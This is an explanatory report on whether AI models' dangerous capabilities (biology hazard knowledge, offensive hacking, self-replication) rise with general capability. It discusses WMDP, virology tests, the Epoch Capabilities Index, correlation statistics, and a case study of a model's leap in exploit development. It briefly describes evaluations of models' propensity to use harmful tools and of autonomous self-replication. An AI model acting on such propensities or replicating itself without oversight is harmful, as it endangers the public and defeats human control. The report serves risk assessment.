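# Whether dangerous AI capabilities track general capability or vary independently

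## What it means for a dangerous capability to track general capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could contribute directly to severe harm. Discussion of the most advanced models focuses mostly on three: knowledge useful for biological weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous replication, in which a model sets up working copies of itself without human help. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), initiatives to draw "red lines" for AI include unauthorised self-replication, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons among the capabilities that need preventive safeguards.

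AI models keep getting better at writing ordinary code, answering science questions and summarising documents, and researchers disagree about whether their dangerous abilities increase with this general improvement. If they do, a government could judge how dangerous a model is from its general test results, and a developer could not limit the danger without also limiting much of what else the model can do. If they do not, a model of middling general skill might be very capable at something dangerous, and general test results would be a poor guide to which models need guarding.

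The answer depends partly on how developers make a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into stages. In pretraining, a model learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Fine-tuning, one kind of post-training, trains the model further on a specific dataset to improve its performance in that dataset's domain. A developer can intervene at any of these stages, for example by removing hazardous documents before pretraining or adding hacking exercises after it. Below, "targeted training" means training on tasks or texts from the hazardous domain itself.

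### How evaluators test for the hazards

A hazard score is a model's result on a test of one dangerous capability. The test may be a set of questions, a set of tasks that the model carries out as an agent in a simulated environment, or a trial in which people attempt something with the model's help.

The easiest way to test a model for dangerous capability in biology is to ask it questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses it because the questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them and a low score reflects missing knowledge. But the scores are only a proxy, and they are hard to check against the real hazard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that secrecy hides much of the evidence on biological weapons and that the law often forbids testing.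 Making a weapon also takes more than knowing facts, and the report's October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that the help AI gives varies from one stage of weapons development to another.

Trials with people come closer to measuring what matters, which is uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic ran such an exercise for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, and thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are estimates by participants and graders. A controlled trial would give the same task to a second group without the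 model and measure the difference. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most hazard scores in biology still come from questions.

Hacking is well suited to agent tasks because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the main types of these tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. In a cyber range, such as those of the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluator gives the model an objective on a simulated network of several machines, and the model must work out the whole chain of attack by itself. Its score is the average share of the steps it completes.

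Evaluators also test autonomous replication with agent tasks, in closed environments where the model must carry out parts of the process, such as obtaining computing resources or starting a copy. A trial with human helpers would not test the relevant ability, because the concern is that a model could replicate without human help.

All of these tests are meant to measure what a model can do, which can differ from what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' inclination to use harmful tools with their ratings on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, and found only a weak correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini had one of the highest propensities for harm and Claude had a much lower one than most of its peers. In biology, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found a scatter of results suggesting that a model's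 hazardous knowledge may be independent of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Some researchers include refusals in the definition of dangerous capability. *FUSE* (2026) defines it as a model's ability to advance an outside adversary along a path of misuse, and splits it into knowledge, defence and harm. That definition is useful for judging how risky a product is today, but this report uses "dangerous capability" to mean the ability alone, because a developer can change a model's refusals without changing what the model knows.

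### One number for general capability

Testing whether a dangerous capability tracks general capability requires a measure of general capability. A general capability score is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. This report uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, as its example throughout. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index drew on 41 benchmarks.

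A plain average would not do, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the strength of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess ratings, as Epoch AI explains it: players have a rating, and so do chess puzzles. The formula is

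predicted score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, given by its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how fast the score rises as C − D increases. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1), or 73%, and a model 10 points below it has a predicted score of 27%.

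Slopes vary a good deal between real tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 extra points to climb from 20% to 80% on the first and about 13 on the second. Far above or below a benchmark's difficulty, the curve is flat, and models of quite different strength get nearly the same score. A hazard test that every recent model passes therefore cannot show whether one of them has become more capable than the rest.

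The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (released August 2025) at 150, and scores all other models relative to them. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7.

### What the general score leaves over

The residual is the part of a model's hazard score that its general capability score does not predict. If the formula predicts 73% and the model scores 85%, the residual is +12 percentage points. A small residual means little because the general capability score is an estimate. An error of 3 ECI points, about the width of the interval for Claude Opus 5, would lower the 73% prediction to 67% or raise it to 79%.

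Residuals are also common outside hazardous domains. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity. It predicts benchmark scores fairly well. The average R² (the share of the variation between models that the predictions account for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the residuals follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image benchmark where Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things.

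Epoch AI also computes versions of the index from the benchmarks of a single domain. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models scored below their general score on mathematics, by a margin that may be narrowing, and above it on software engineering across most generations. Epoch AI also has a Cyber ECI for cybersecurity, which the general index barely covers. Because Epoch AI rescales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, these indexes can show that a model is unusually strong or weak in a domain, but not that skills in different domains improve together.

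### Four things that "track" can mean

The claim that dangerous capabilities track general capability can mean any of four things, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

The weakest version of the claim is that hazard scores rise with general scores across many models. This is only a correlation, and it is easy to find across a wide enough range of models. The scores on Epoch AI's list run from 54, for a small open model of April 2023, to 162, for Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. Across that range, almost any skill will rise with almost any other, because the models at the bottom are bad at everything.

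A stronger claim is that the general score closely predicts the hazard score of a single new frontier model. Developers need such a prediction when deciding how to guard a model before release, but the claim can be false even when the correlation is very high. The five models in the table are invented. Their predicted scores come from the formula with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, which roughly fit Models 1 to 4.

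| Model | General score | Predicted hazard score | Actual hazard score | Residual (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 5% | 6% | +1 |
| 2 | 130 | 12% | 10% | −2 |
| 3 | 140 | 27% | 30% | +3 |
| 4 | 150 | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| 5 (newest) | 160 | 73% | 95% | +22 |

The models rank in the same order by hazard score as by general score, and the correlation between the two scores is about 0.95. Yet the curve's prediction for Model 5 is far too low. Model 5 has a hazard score of 95%, which the curve predicts for a model with a general score of about 179, 19 points above Model 5's. At the recent pace of the real frontier, 19 points is about sixteen months of progress, so anyone who had relied on the correlation to prepare for Model 5 would have been that far behind.

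The third claim is that developers cannot change the hazard score through training without also changing the general score. If this is false, the dangerous capability is separable, meaning that someone can raise or lower it while general performance stays about the same. Correlations cannot settle the question. If every developer trains on large amounts of code, every developer's models will get better at both programming and hacking, whether or not it was possible to improve one without the other. Even Model 5 is weak evidence, since its residual might come from targeted training, a quirk of the test or something nobody intended. Better evidence comes from an experiment that compares both scores for two versions of one model that differ only in their exposure to hazardous material.

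Such an experiment still leaves room for argument over what counts as "about the same". An average over dozens of benchmarks can hide a large loss in one of them, so a method that removes dangerous virology knowledge but also ruins performance on ordinary virology might barely lower the general score. Separability may also hold in only one direction, because a skill that is easy to add by fine-tuning may be hard to remove afterward.

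The last claim is about whether a separation lasts, and it arises only if a separation is possible. A developer may produce a model with strong general skills and a low hazard score, and further training may then restore the dangerous capability, which is called relearning. Relearning matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or retrain them. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, a separation may still be worth having even if an outsider with access to the parameters could undo it with a week of retraining.

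### The main answers

On one view, dangerous capabilities are by-products of general skill. Planning an attack on a network or an experiment with a pathogen draws on the same reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge as harmless work, so a model that gets better at harmless work will also get better at dangerous work, whether or not its developer wants that.

A second view is that dangerous capabilities depend on targeted training. On this view, general skill gives a model the potential to be dangerous, but it becomes dangerous in practice only when its developer trains it on hacking, hazardous biology or closely related subjects. Two models with equal general scores can therefore differ widely in how dangerous they are.

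The third answer is that developers can remove hazards that depend on specific knowledge. If a danger depends on a limited set of facts that a model cannot easily work out by reasoning, a developer can keep those facts out of the training data or erase them later by unlearning (changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest), with little effect on the model's other capabilities.

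## Hazard knowledge scores across dozens of language models

If dangerous capabilities are by-products of general skill, models with higher general scores should also have higher hazard scores, whoever built them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of this in *Safetywashing*, though their aim was to find out whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety at all, or whether a developer could raise the scores just by training a bigger model. They compared many safety benchmarks, including WMDP, with a general capability score.

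The paper no longer represents the frontier, since the strongest models it covers are Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, both open-weight models from spring 2024. But its method is simple enough to follow in full, and its result is still a good starting point.

### How the 2024 measurement worked

Ren and colleagues compared 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 12 general benchmarks covering mathematics, medical exam questions, logic, common sense and general knowledge. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't outweigh those on which all the models score about the same. A rescaled score of +1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average for that benchmark.

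To turn the 12 numbers for each model into one, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark. The weights w are the same for all models, their squares add up to 1, and they make the variance of the capability scores as large as possible. The capability scores captured 70.8% of the variation in the table, compared with the little more than a twelfth they would capture if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. For a separate set of 27 base models, which have only been pretrained, the figure was 78.3%.

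On this scale, the average chat model scores 0. Llama-3 70B Instruct scores 4.58, Llama-2 7B Chat scores −1.86, and the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, scores −7.56.

The last step was to compare the capability score with each safety benchmark by Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the models. With n models, no ties, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

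The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Because it ignores the distances between scores, it doesn't show how far ahead a model is. The five invented models in the previous section have a Spearman correlation of 1, even though the newest one scores 22 percentage points higher than predicted.

These are the results for WMDP, with correlations written as percentages:

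| WMDP subject | Chat models: capability score | Base models: capability score | Chat models: training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −92.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −90.8% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −88.4% | −85.7% |

The signs are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model. They count hazardous knowledge as unsafe, so a model that answers more WMDP questions correctly gets a lower score. The negative signs therefore mean that models with more general skill nearly always know more about hazardous subjects.

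Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ren and colleagues had figures or estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. They calculated the estimates by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by 6, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes to about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Compute predicts the ranking in biology slightly better than the capability score does. That fits the by-product view, but a longer training run usually includes more hazardous text, so either the better general skills or the extra hazardous text could have raised the WMDP score.

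The 87.5% correlation between WMDP's biology questions and the capability score is high even compared with ordinary exams. Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. MMLU, a test of general knowledge in dozens of academic subjects, is a better comparison. It correlates with the capability score at 83.2%, even though it is one of the 12 benchmarks that make up that score and WMDP is not. By this measure, WMDP's biology questions behave like another test of general knowledge.

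### One exam among others

WMDP may behave like a general test partly because it has a similar format. Each question has four possible answers, one of them correct, so random guessing gets 25%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* took the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so the model did not need to write one.

Eight of the 12 general benchmarks are multiple choice, like WMDP. Among chat models, their correlation with the capability score averages 87%, compared with 76% for the four benchmarks that require the model to produce its own answer. Among base models, the averages are 91% and 81%. Because most of the capability score comes from multiple-choice tests, another multiple-choice test will tend to correlate with it whatever its subject. WMDP also overlaps in subject with one of the eight, MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions. Some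 of the correlation between WMDP and general capability therefore comes from similarity between the tests, though the gap of about 10 points suggests that format explains only a modest part of it.

The exam is also fairly easy by now. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the human expert baseline on WMDP at 60% and OpenAI's 2024 model o1 at around 87%, and describes the test as focused on theory. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gets about 55% on the biology questions, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. Nobody would expect a model that small to be nearly as useful in a laboratory as an expert, so WMDP must measure broad recall, as a general knowledge test does.

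*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that developers can train a model to do well on a benchmark without giving it the underlying ability. The same problem affects attempts to remove hazardous knowledge, since unlearning methods also commonly target WMDP.

Ren and colleagues used one other set of hazard tests, CyberSecEval 2, and its results were much less uniform. On the part about exploiting software, the correlation with general capability had a magnitude of only about 50% for chat models and 38% for base models. On the part about helping with cyberattacks, the correlation even changed sign between the two groups, but that part measures how often a model gives a safe response, so refusals affect it. The exploitation result is harder to dismiss, but with the models of 2024 there was no good way to tell whether most of them were so bad at the tasks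 that their ranking was largely noise, or whether practical hacking depends less on general skill than exam questions about hacking do.

### The effect of comparing very unequal models

The chat models in the study range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. As with the models on Epoch AI's list, a range this wide raises the correlation between almost any two tests. Eight of the 26 models are different sizes of one model, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, so the study has fewer than 26 independent observations.

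For a developer guarding a new model, the comparison that matters is with the others near the top. The seven strongest chat models in the study have capability scores between 2.46 and 4.85, with a standard deviation about 30% of that for all 26.

Suppose the correlation between general and hazard scores across all models is 0.87. The published figures are rank correlations, but this example treats 0.87 as an ordinary linear correlation. The general score then accounts for 0.87² = 0.757 of the variance in hazard scores, leaving 0.243 in the residuals.

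Now keep only models whose general scores spread 30% as widely. The part of the variance that comes from the general score shrinks by a factor of 0.3² = 0.09, to 0.068. If the residuals are as large among strong models as among weak ones, their part stays at 0.243. The total is 0.311, of which the general score accounts for 0.068/0.311, or 22%. The correlation is the square root of that, about 0.47. In general, if r is the correlation over all models and u is the ratio of the narrow spread to the wide one, the correlation in the narrow group is

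r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

The line and the size of the residuals are unchanged in this example, but the models are now so close together that their order depends mostly on the residuals. Predicting each model's hazard score from its general score would give errors only about 12% smaller than guessing the group average. So a correlation of 0.87 among all models is compatible with very poor predictions of which frontier model is the most hazardous. A correlation of 0.47 among frontier models also would not prove that the relationship between the hazard and general capability had weakened.

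Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks shows how the range of models affects correlations in real data. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared every pair that at least five models had taken. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. Some of the high values come from benchmarks that cover a long period, such as one by the research organisation METR that measures the length of tasks a model can complete and has results for models from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI adds that current models differ on some of these benchmarks despite the high correlations.

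Epoch AI's figures give some idea of what to expect from a hazard benchmark, although none of its four categories covers a hazard. Correlations between benchmarks are only 0.11 lower across domains than within them, which suggests that a test in a new domain will usually agree fairly well with existing tests. How well is hard to predict, because the ECI's correlation with its component benchmarks has a median of 0.90 but is as low as 0.46 for one of them.

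Another approach is to compare model sizes within one family, which removes many of the differences between developers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* did this for Meta's Llama-3 models. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 55% with 1 billion parameters to about 85% with 405 billion, or roughly 3.5 percentage points for each doubling in size. Results were similar for the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. Differences in how much hazardous data developers use therefore can't fully explain the correlation in the 2024 study. But larger Llama models are also better at mathematics, history and poetry, so the comparison doesn't show whether Meta could have made those improvements without also increasing the models' hazardous knowledge.

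### Practical virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a harder test of whether the correlation extends beyond textbook knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the test was created because success in laboratory science often depends on experience and on tacit knowledge that is hard to find written down, and traditional exam questions do not capture these well.

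The test has 322 questions, which its makers developed with 57 virologists. Many are based on problems the virologists had run into in their own experiments, and many include images. SecureBio says the questions cover methods that could serve both legitimate research and misuse, and it left out openly hazardous material and general laboratory technique. To get a question right, a model has to select all the correct answers and no others, which makes lucky guesses much rarer than on questions with four options and one right answer.

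Experts find the test difficult. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. SecureBio now gives this average as 21.6%. Models already scored higher than the virologists when the test came out, and their lead has since grown.

| Model | Tested or released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
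| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version | November 2026 | about 61% |

The latest figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and are for a version of the model without its biological content filters. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised edition of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts, so exploiting the answer format probably does not explain its score.

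AI Frontiers reported that, at the test's launch, GPT-4o outperformed 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%. Most general benchmarks would rank these models in roughly the same order. AI Frontiers attributed the results to models improving at all sciences, including virology. This is good evidence that WMDP's correlation is not only an effect of its format, because scores also rose on practical questions that experts wrote to be hard to look up.

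It is less clear how closely the general score predicts a new model's VCT score. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the VCT score rose by about 17 percentage points in 19 months. If general capability grew at Epoch AI's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, it rose by about 22 points over the same time. In the formula from the previous section, that corresponds to a slope of about 0.03, much shallower than the 0.08 and 0.21 of Epoch AI's two example benchmarks. This is a rough estimate from two models, but if the curve is that shallow, a small residual can represent a lot of progress. A model that beat its predicted VCT score by 5 percentage points would be about half a year ahead of where its general score puts it.

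SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra also suggest that residuals of a few points are common. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT and modestly higher on a similar test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. A single general score cannot predict both gains and losses in neighbouring parts of biology. Because the changes are small, some may be noise, which a general score would not have predicted either.

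Other recent models also have similar scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores between 48.3% and 61% on the human pathogen test for a group of current models, all above the human expert reference. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by contrast, a programming model scored at or below other open models, and roughly level with the experts, on both the VCT and the pathogen test. The model may have learned less biology because its developer concentrated on code, or it may have been weaker overall.

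Refusals make all these comparisons harder. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, it found that Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions, and that GPT-5.4 refused 35%. If refusals count as wrong answers, a capable model that refuses often will get a very low hazard score. SecureBio excludes refusals, so its score depends only on the questions the model answered, which may well be easier than the rest. Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 by this method after answering less than a tenth of the questions. With either method, the residual can reflect the developer's safety training more than the model's knowledge.

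A high VCT score also does not mean that a model is equally helpful to its users. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that biology novices scored 28% on the test with a model's help, while recent models scored 55% to 61% on their own. A laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant uplift.

### More than one hazard at a time

Most of this evidence is about biology, and other hazards may not follow general capability even if biological knowledge does. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models on several hazards and on general benchmarks, and plotted the hazard results against capability. Each hazard had a "yellow line", an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards, and a "red line" beyond which development or deployment should stop.

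No model crossed a red line for any hazard, and none crossed the yellow line for offensive hacking. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. For self-replication, most models were below the yellow line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were above it. These results show that a model with a given level of general capability can raise quite different levels of concern about different hazards. They cannot show that one hazard was growing faster than another, because the laboratory drew each line separately.

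The report's general results also show that a single score can hide large differences between models. QwQ-32b, a reasoning model from Alibaba, got 70% on competition mathematics problems where GPT-4o got 20%. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, QwQ-32b got 8.5% and GPT-4o got 34.6%. A composite score would put the two models closer together than either comparison suggests. The assistant benchmark is probably the relevant one for hazards that require a model to carry out a long series of actions, such as an attack on a network. A general score weighted heavily toward mathematics would be misleading for those hazards.

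The laboratory updated its assessment in February 2026, with harder hacking scenarios and newer models for some of the risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* now covers five areas and no longer includes biology or chemistry.

### Studies from 2026

Several studies from 2026 come close to testing whether hazard scores follow general scores among current models, but each leaves out one of the two sets of scores.

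*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) has the largest sample, with 32 models. It scored model-generated protein sequences for hazardous function and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between those scores and how often a model generated a valid sequence. Adjusting for differences in refusals did not change the correlation. The result resembles Ren and colleagues', with a more practical task and newer models, but writing valid sequences is a skill within biology, and a model could be good at it and still be mediocre at everything else. The two measures also belong to one series of filters, and if a sequence has to be valid before it can count as hazardous, that requirement produces some of the correlation. The result is equally consistent with the by-product view and the view that targeted training matters.

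*FUSE* tested 12 models on hazardous knowledge and compared the results with two other measures of risk. Knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the models' resistance to misuse and 0.47 with the severity of the harm in their answers. The 95% interval for the severity correlation ran from −0.22 to 0.85, which is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a strong positive one. The study did not include a general capability score, but it shows the limits of such a small sample. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 before the usual test can distinguish it from chance.

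*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows the danger of small samples even more clearly. One benchmark's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 when the sample grew to 20. Anyone who had stopped at nine models would have reported a strong link with general capability. These benchmarks measure safe behaviour, so the result is not direct evidence about dangerous capabilities.

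A proper test at the frontier is now possible in biology. SecureBio publishes its scores for models from nine companies and combines them into a Bio Capabilities Index using the same method as the ECI, so researchers could compare the two indexes model by model. Finding enough models of similar strength would be difficult. If the true correlation among them is 0.47, as in the worked example, a study would need about 33 models for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Few companies build frontier models, and adding older and smaller ones to the sample would widen the range of general scores and push the correlation back up.

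## The jump in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected companies and open-source developers because it considered the model too good at hacking for a general release. The correlations from 2024 could not show how well a general score predicts the hazard score of one new model. Mythos Preview is a single case that can be examined closely, because several organisations measured its hacking skill and Anthropic offered an explanation for it.

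*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking abilities. It attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and adds that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and attacking software. If this is right, the jump supports the view that dangerous capabilities are by-products of general skill. But the claim comes from the developer, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check it.

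### Three explanations

The by-product explanation is more plausible than the size of the jump might suggest. Most of the work in attacking real software is ordinary programming: reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it might fail, running it, and working out why the last attempt did nothing. Suppose an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. Raising that probability from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the attack from about 1% to about 36%. A moderate gain in general reliability can therefore cause a large jump in hacking success, even without extra training in hacking.

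Mythos Preview also improved outside security. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) describes an external test on an unpublished machine-learning problem. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two.

Sceptics suspect that the gain came from reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Hacking suits this method well because attacks are easy to check, there is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on, and developers already have isolated environments for training coding agents. Anthropic could also have turned the hacking tests from its safety evaluations into training tasks.

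The sceptics also argue that the pattern of the gains suggests targeted training, because Mythos Preview seemed to improve far more at hacking than at most other things. In their view, larger pretraining runs make a model modestly better at almost everything, while a steep rise in one domain usually comes from targeted training, as it did in competition mathematics and programming. They are speculating from outside the company, but their explanation fits what people know about how developers have produced other sudden gains.

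A third explanation is that Anthropic's statement is true but hacking practice still contributed. Anthropic's usual training may include some hacking-like tasks, and "not explicitly trained" may mean only that it did not add more of them than usual. If 2% of a developer's reinforcement learning consists of security exercises, for example, a run ten times as large contains ten times as much hacking practice, even though the developer has not changed the mix or tried to produce a better hacker. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks, a stronger claim than Carlini and colleagues made.

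If this third explanation is right, hacking skill would rise with general capability as long as developers kept the same training mix, but a developer could limit it by leaving out the security exercises.

### Finding weaknesses and exploiting them

Hacking requires at least two skills: finding weaknesses in software (vulnerability discovery) and turning a known weakness into unauthorised access or control (exploit development). Mythos Preview may not have improved equally at both.

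The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two months earlier. The figures for ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks of exploit development, come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The rest come from Carlini and colleagues and the system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known weaknesses from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
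| Less severe crashes found in open-source projects | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Full control of a program in the same projects | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for weaknesses in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Exploits using the intended weakness, out of 898 tasks (ExploitGym) | 15 | 157 |
| Full code execution, out of 41 browser weaknesses (ExploitBench) | 0 | 21 |

The tasks in the first two rows need little or no exploit development, and Claude Mythos Preview shows solid gains on them. In the other four rows, it can do tasks its predecessor almost never could.

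The Firefox result is limited evidence of broad skill. According to Anthropic, nearly every successful run relied on the same two bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. ExploitGym gives better evidence of breadth, because Cheng and colleagues found improvements on all three types of target: browser code, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both new benchmarks, though the ExploitBench team checked the results on its own benchmark.

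Mythos Preview's skill at discovering vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. The rise coincides with the model's release, but also with a large increase in spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to search for bugs, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same vulnerabilities.

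Some evidence suggests that they would have. The security startup AISLE says that small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic presented as examples of the new model's skill. In the curl code library, which developers had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false ones. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the security company XBOW tested the model on XBOW's own benchmarks and often got equal or better results at lower cost by giving GPT-5.5, OpenAI's competing model, more time.

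However, some of the model's individual finds are impressive. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found it during a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. Since nobody knew of the flaw, the model cannot have remembered it from its training data. But to show that the model is better at discovery than its predecessors, someone would have to run them on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that the clearest advantages of Mythos Preview are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs matter. Skill at exploit development probably contributes to both, since a model that can exploit a suspected weakness can confirm that it is real.

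This uneven improvement does little to identify the cause, because either targeted practice at writing exploits or a general gain in capability would produce it. The older models were already good at discovery, so a general gain would have left little room for improvement there, but their success at exploitation was close to zero and could rise steeply once they became reliable enough.

### How Epoch AI measured the jump

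Raw success counts exaggerate some gains and hide others, so Epoch AI put hacking benchmarks on a common scale, the Cyber ECI. The first version, from June 2026, used about fifteen benchmarks. Most measure exploit development, and only one focuses explicitly on defence. Epoch AI also corrected for tasks that no model could complete. For example, it treated 65% as the highest possible score on ExploitGym because the benchmark's makers estimated that only 60 to 70% of its weaknesses allow the required kind of attack.

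According to Epoch AI, the current version adds 34 cyber benchmarks to those behind the general index. A first calculation estimates the difficulty D and slope α of every benchmark from all the scores together. A second holds those values fixed and looks only at the cyber benchmarks. For each model, it finds the capability C that makes the following sum as small as possible, apart from a small correction that stabilises the result:

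Σ (σ(α(C − D)) − observed score)²

Benchmarks with steeper slopes count for more in this sum. Suppose a model scores 73% on a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, which by itself implies a capability of 160. It also scores 50% on a test with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, which by itself implies 155. The best fit is about 156, much closer to the estimate from the steeper test. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change a model's position without any change in its skills.

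To get the uncertainty intervals, Epoch AI repeats the calculation 2,000 times with varied benchmark estimates and random resamples of each model's scores. Each interval covers the middle 90% of the results.

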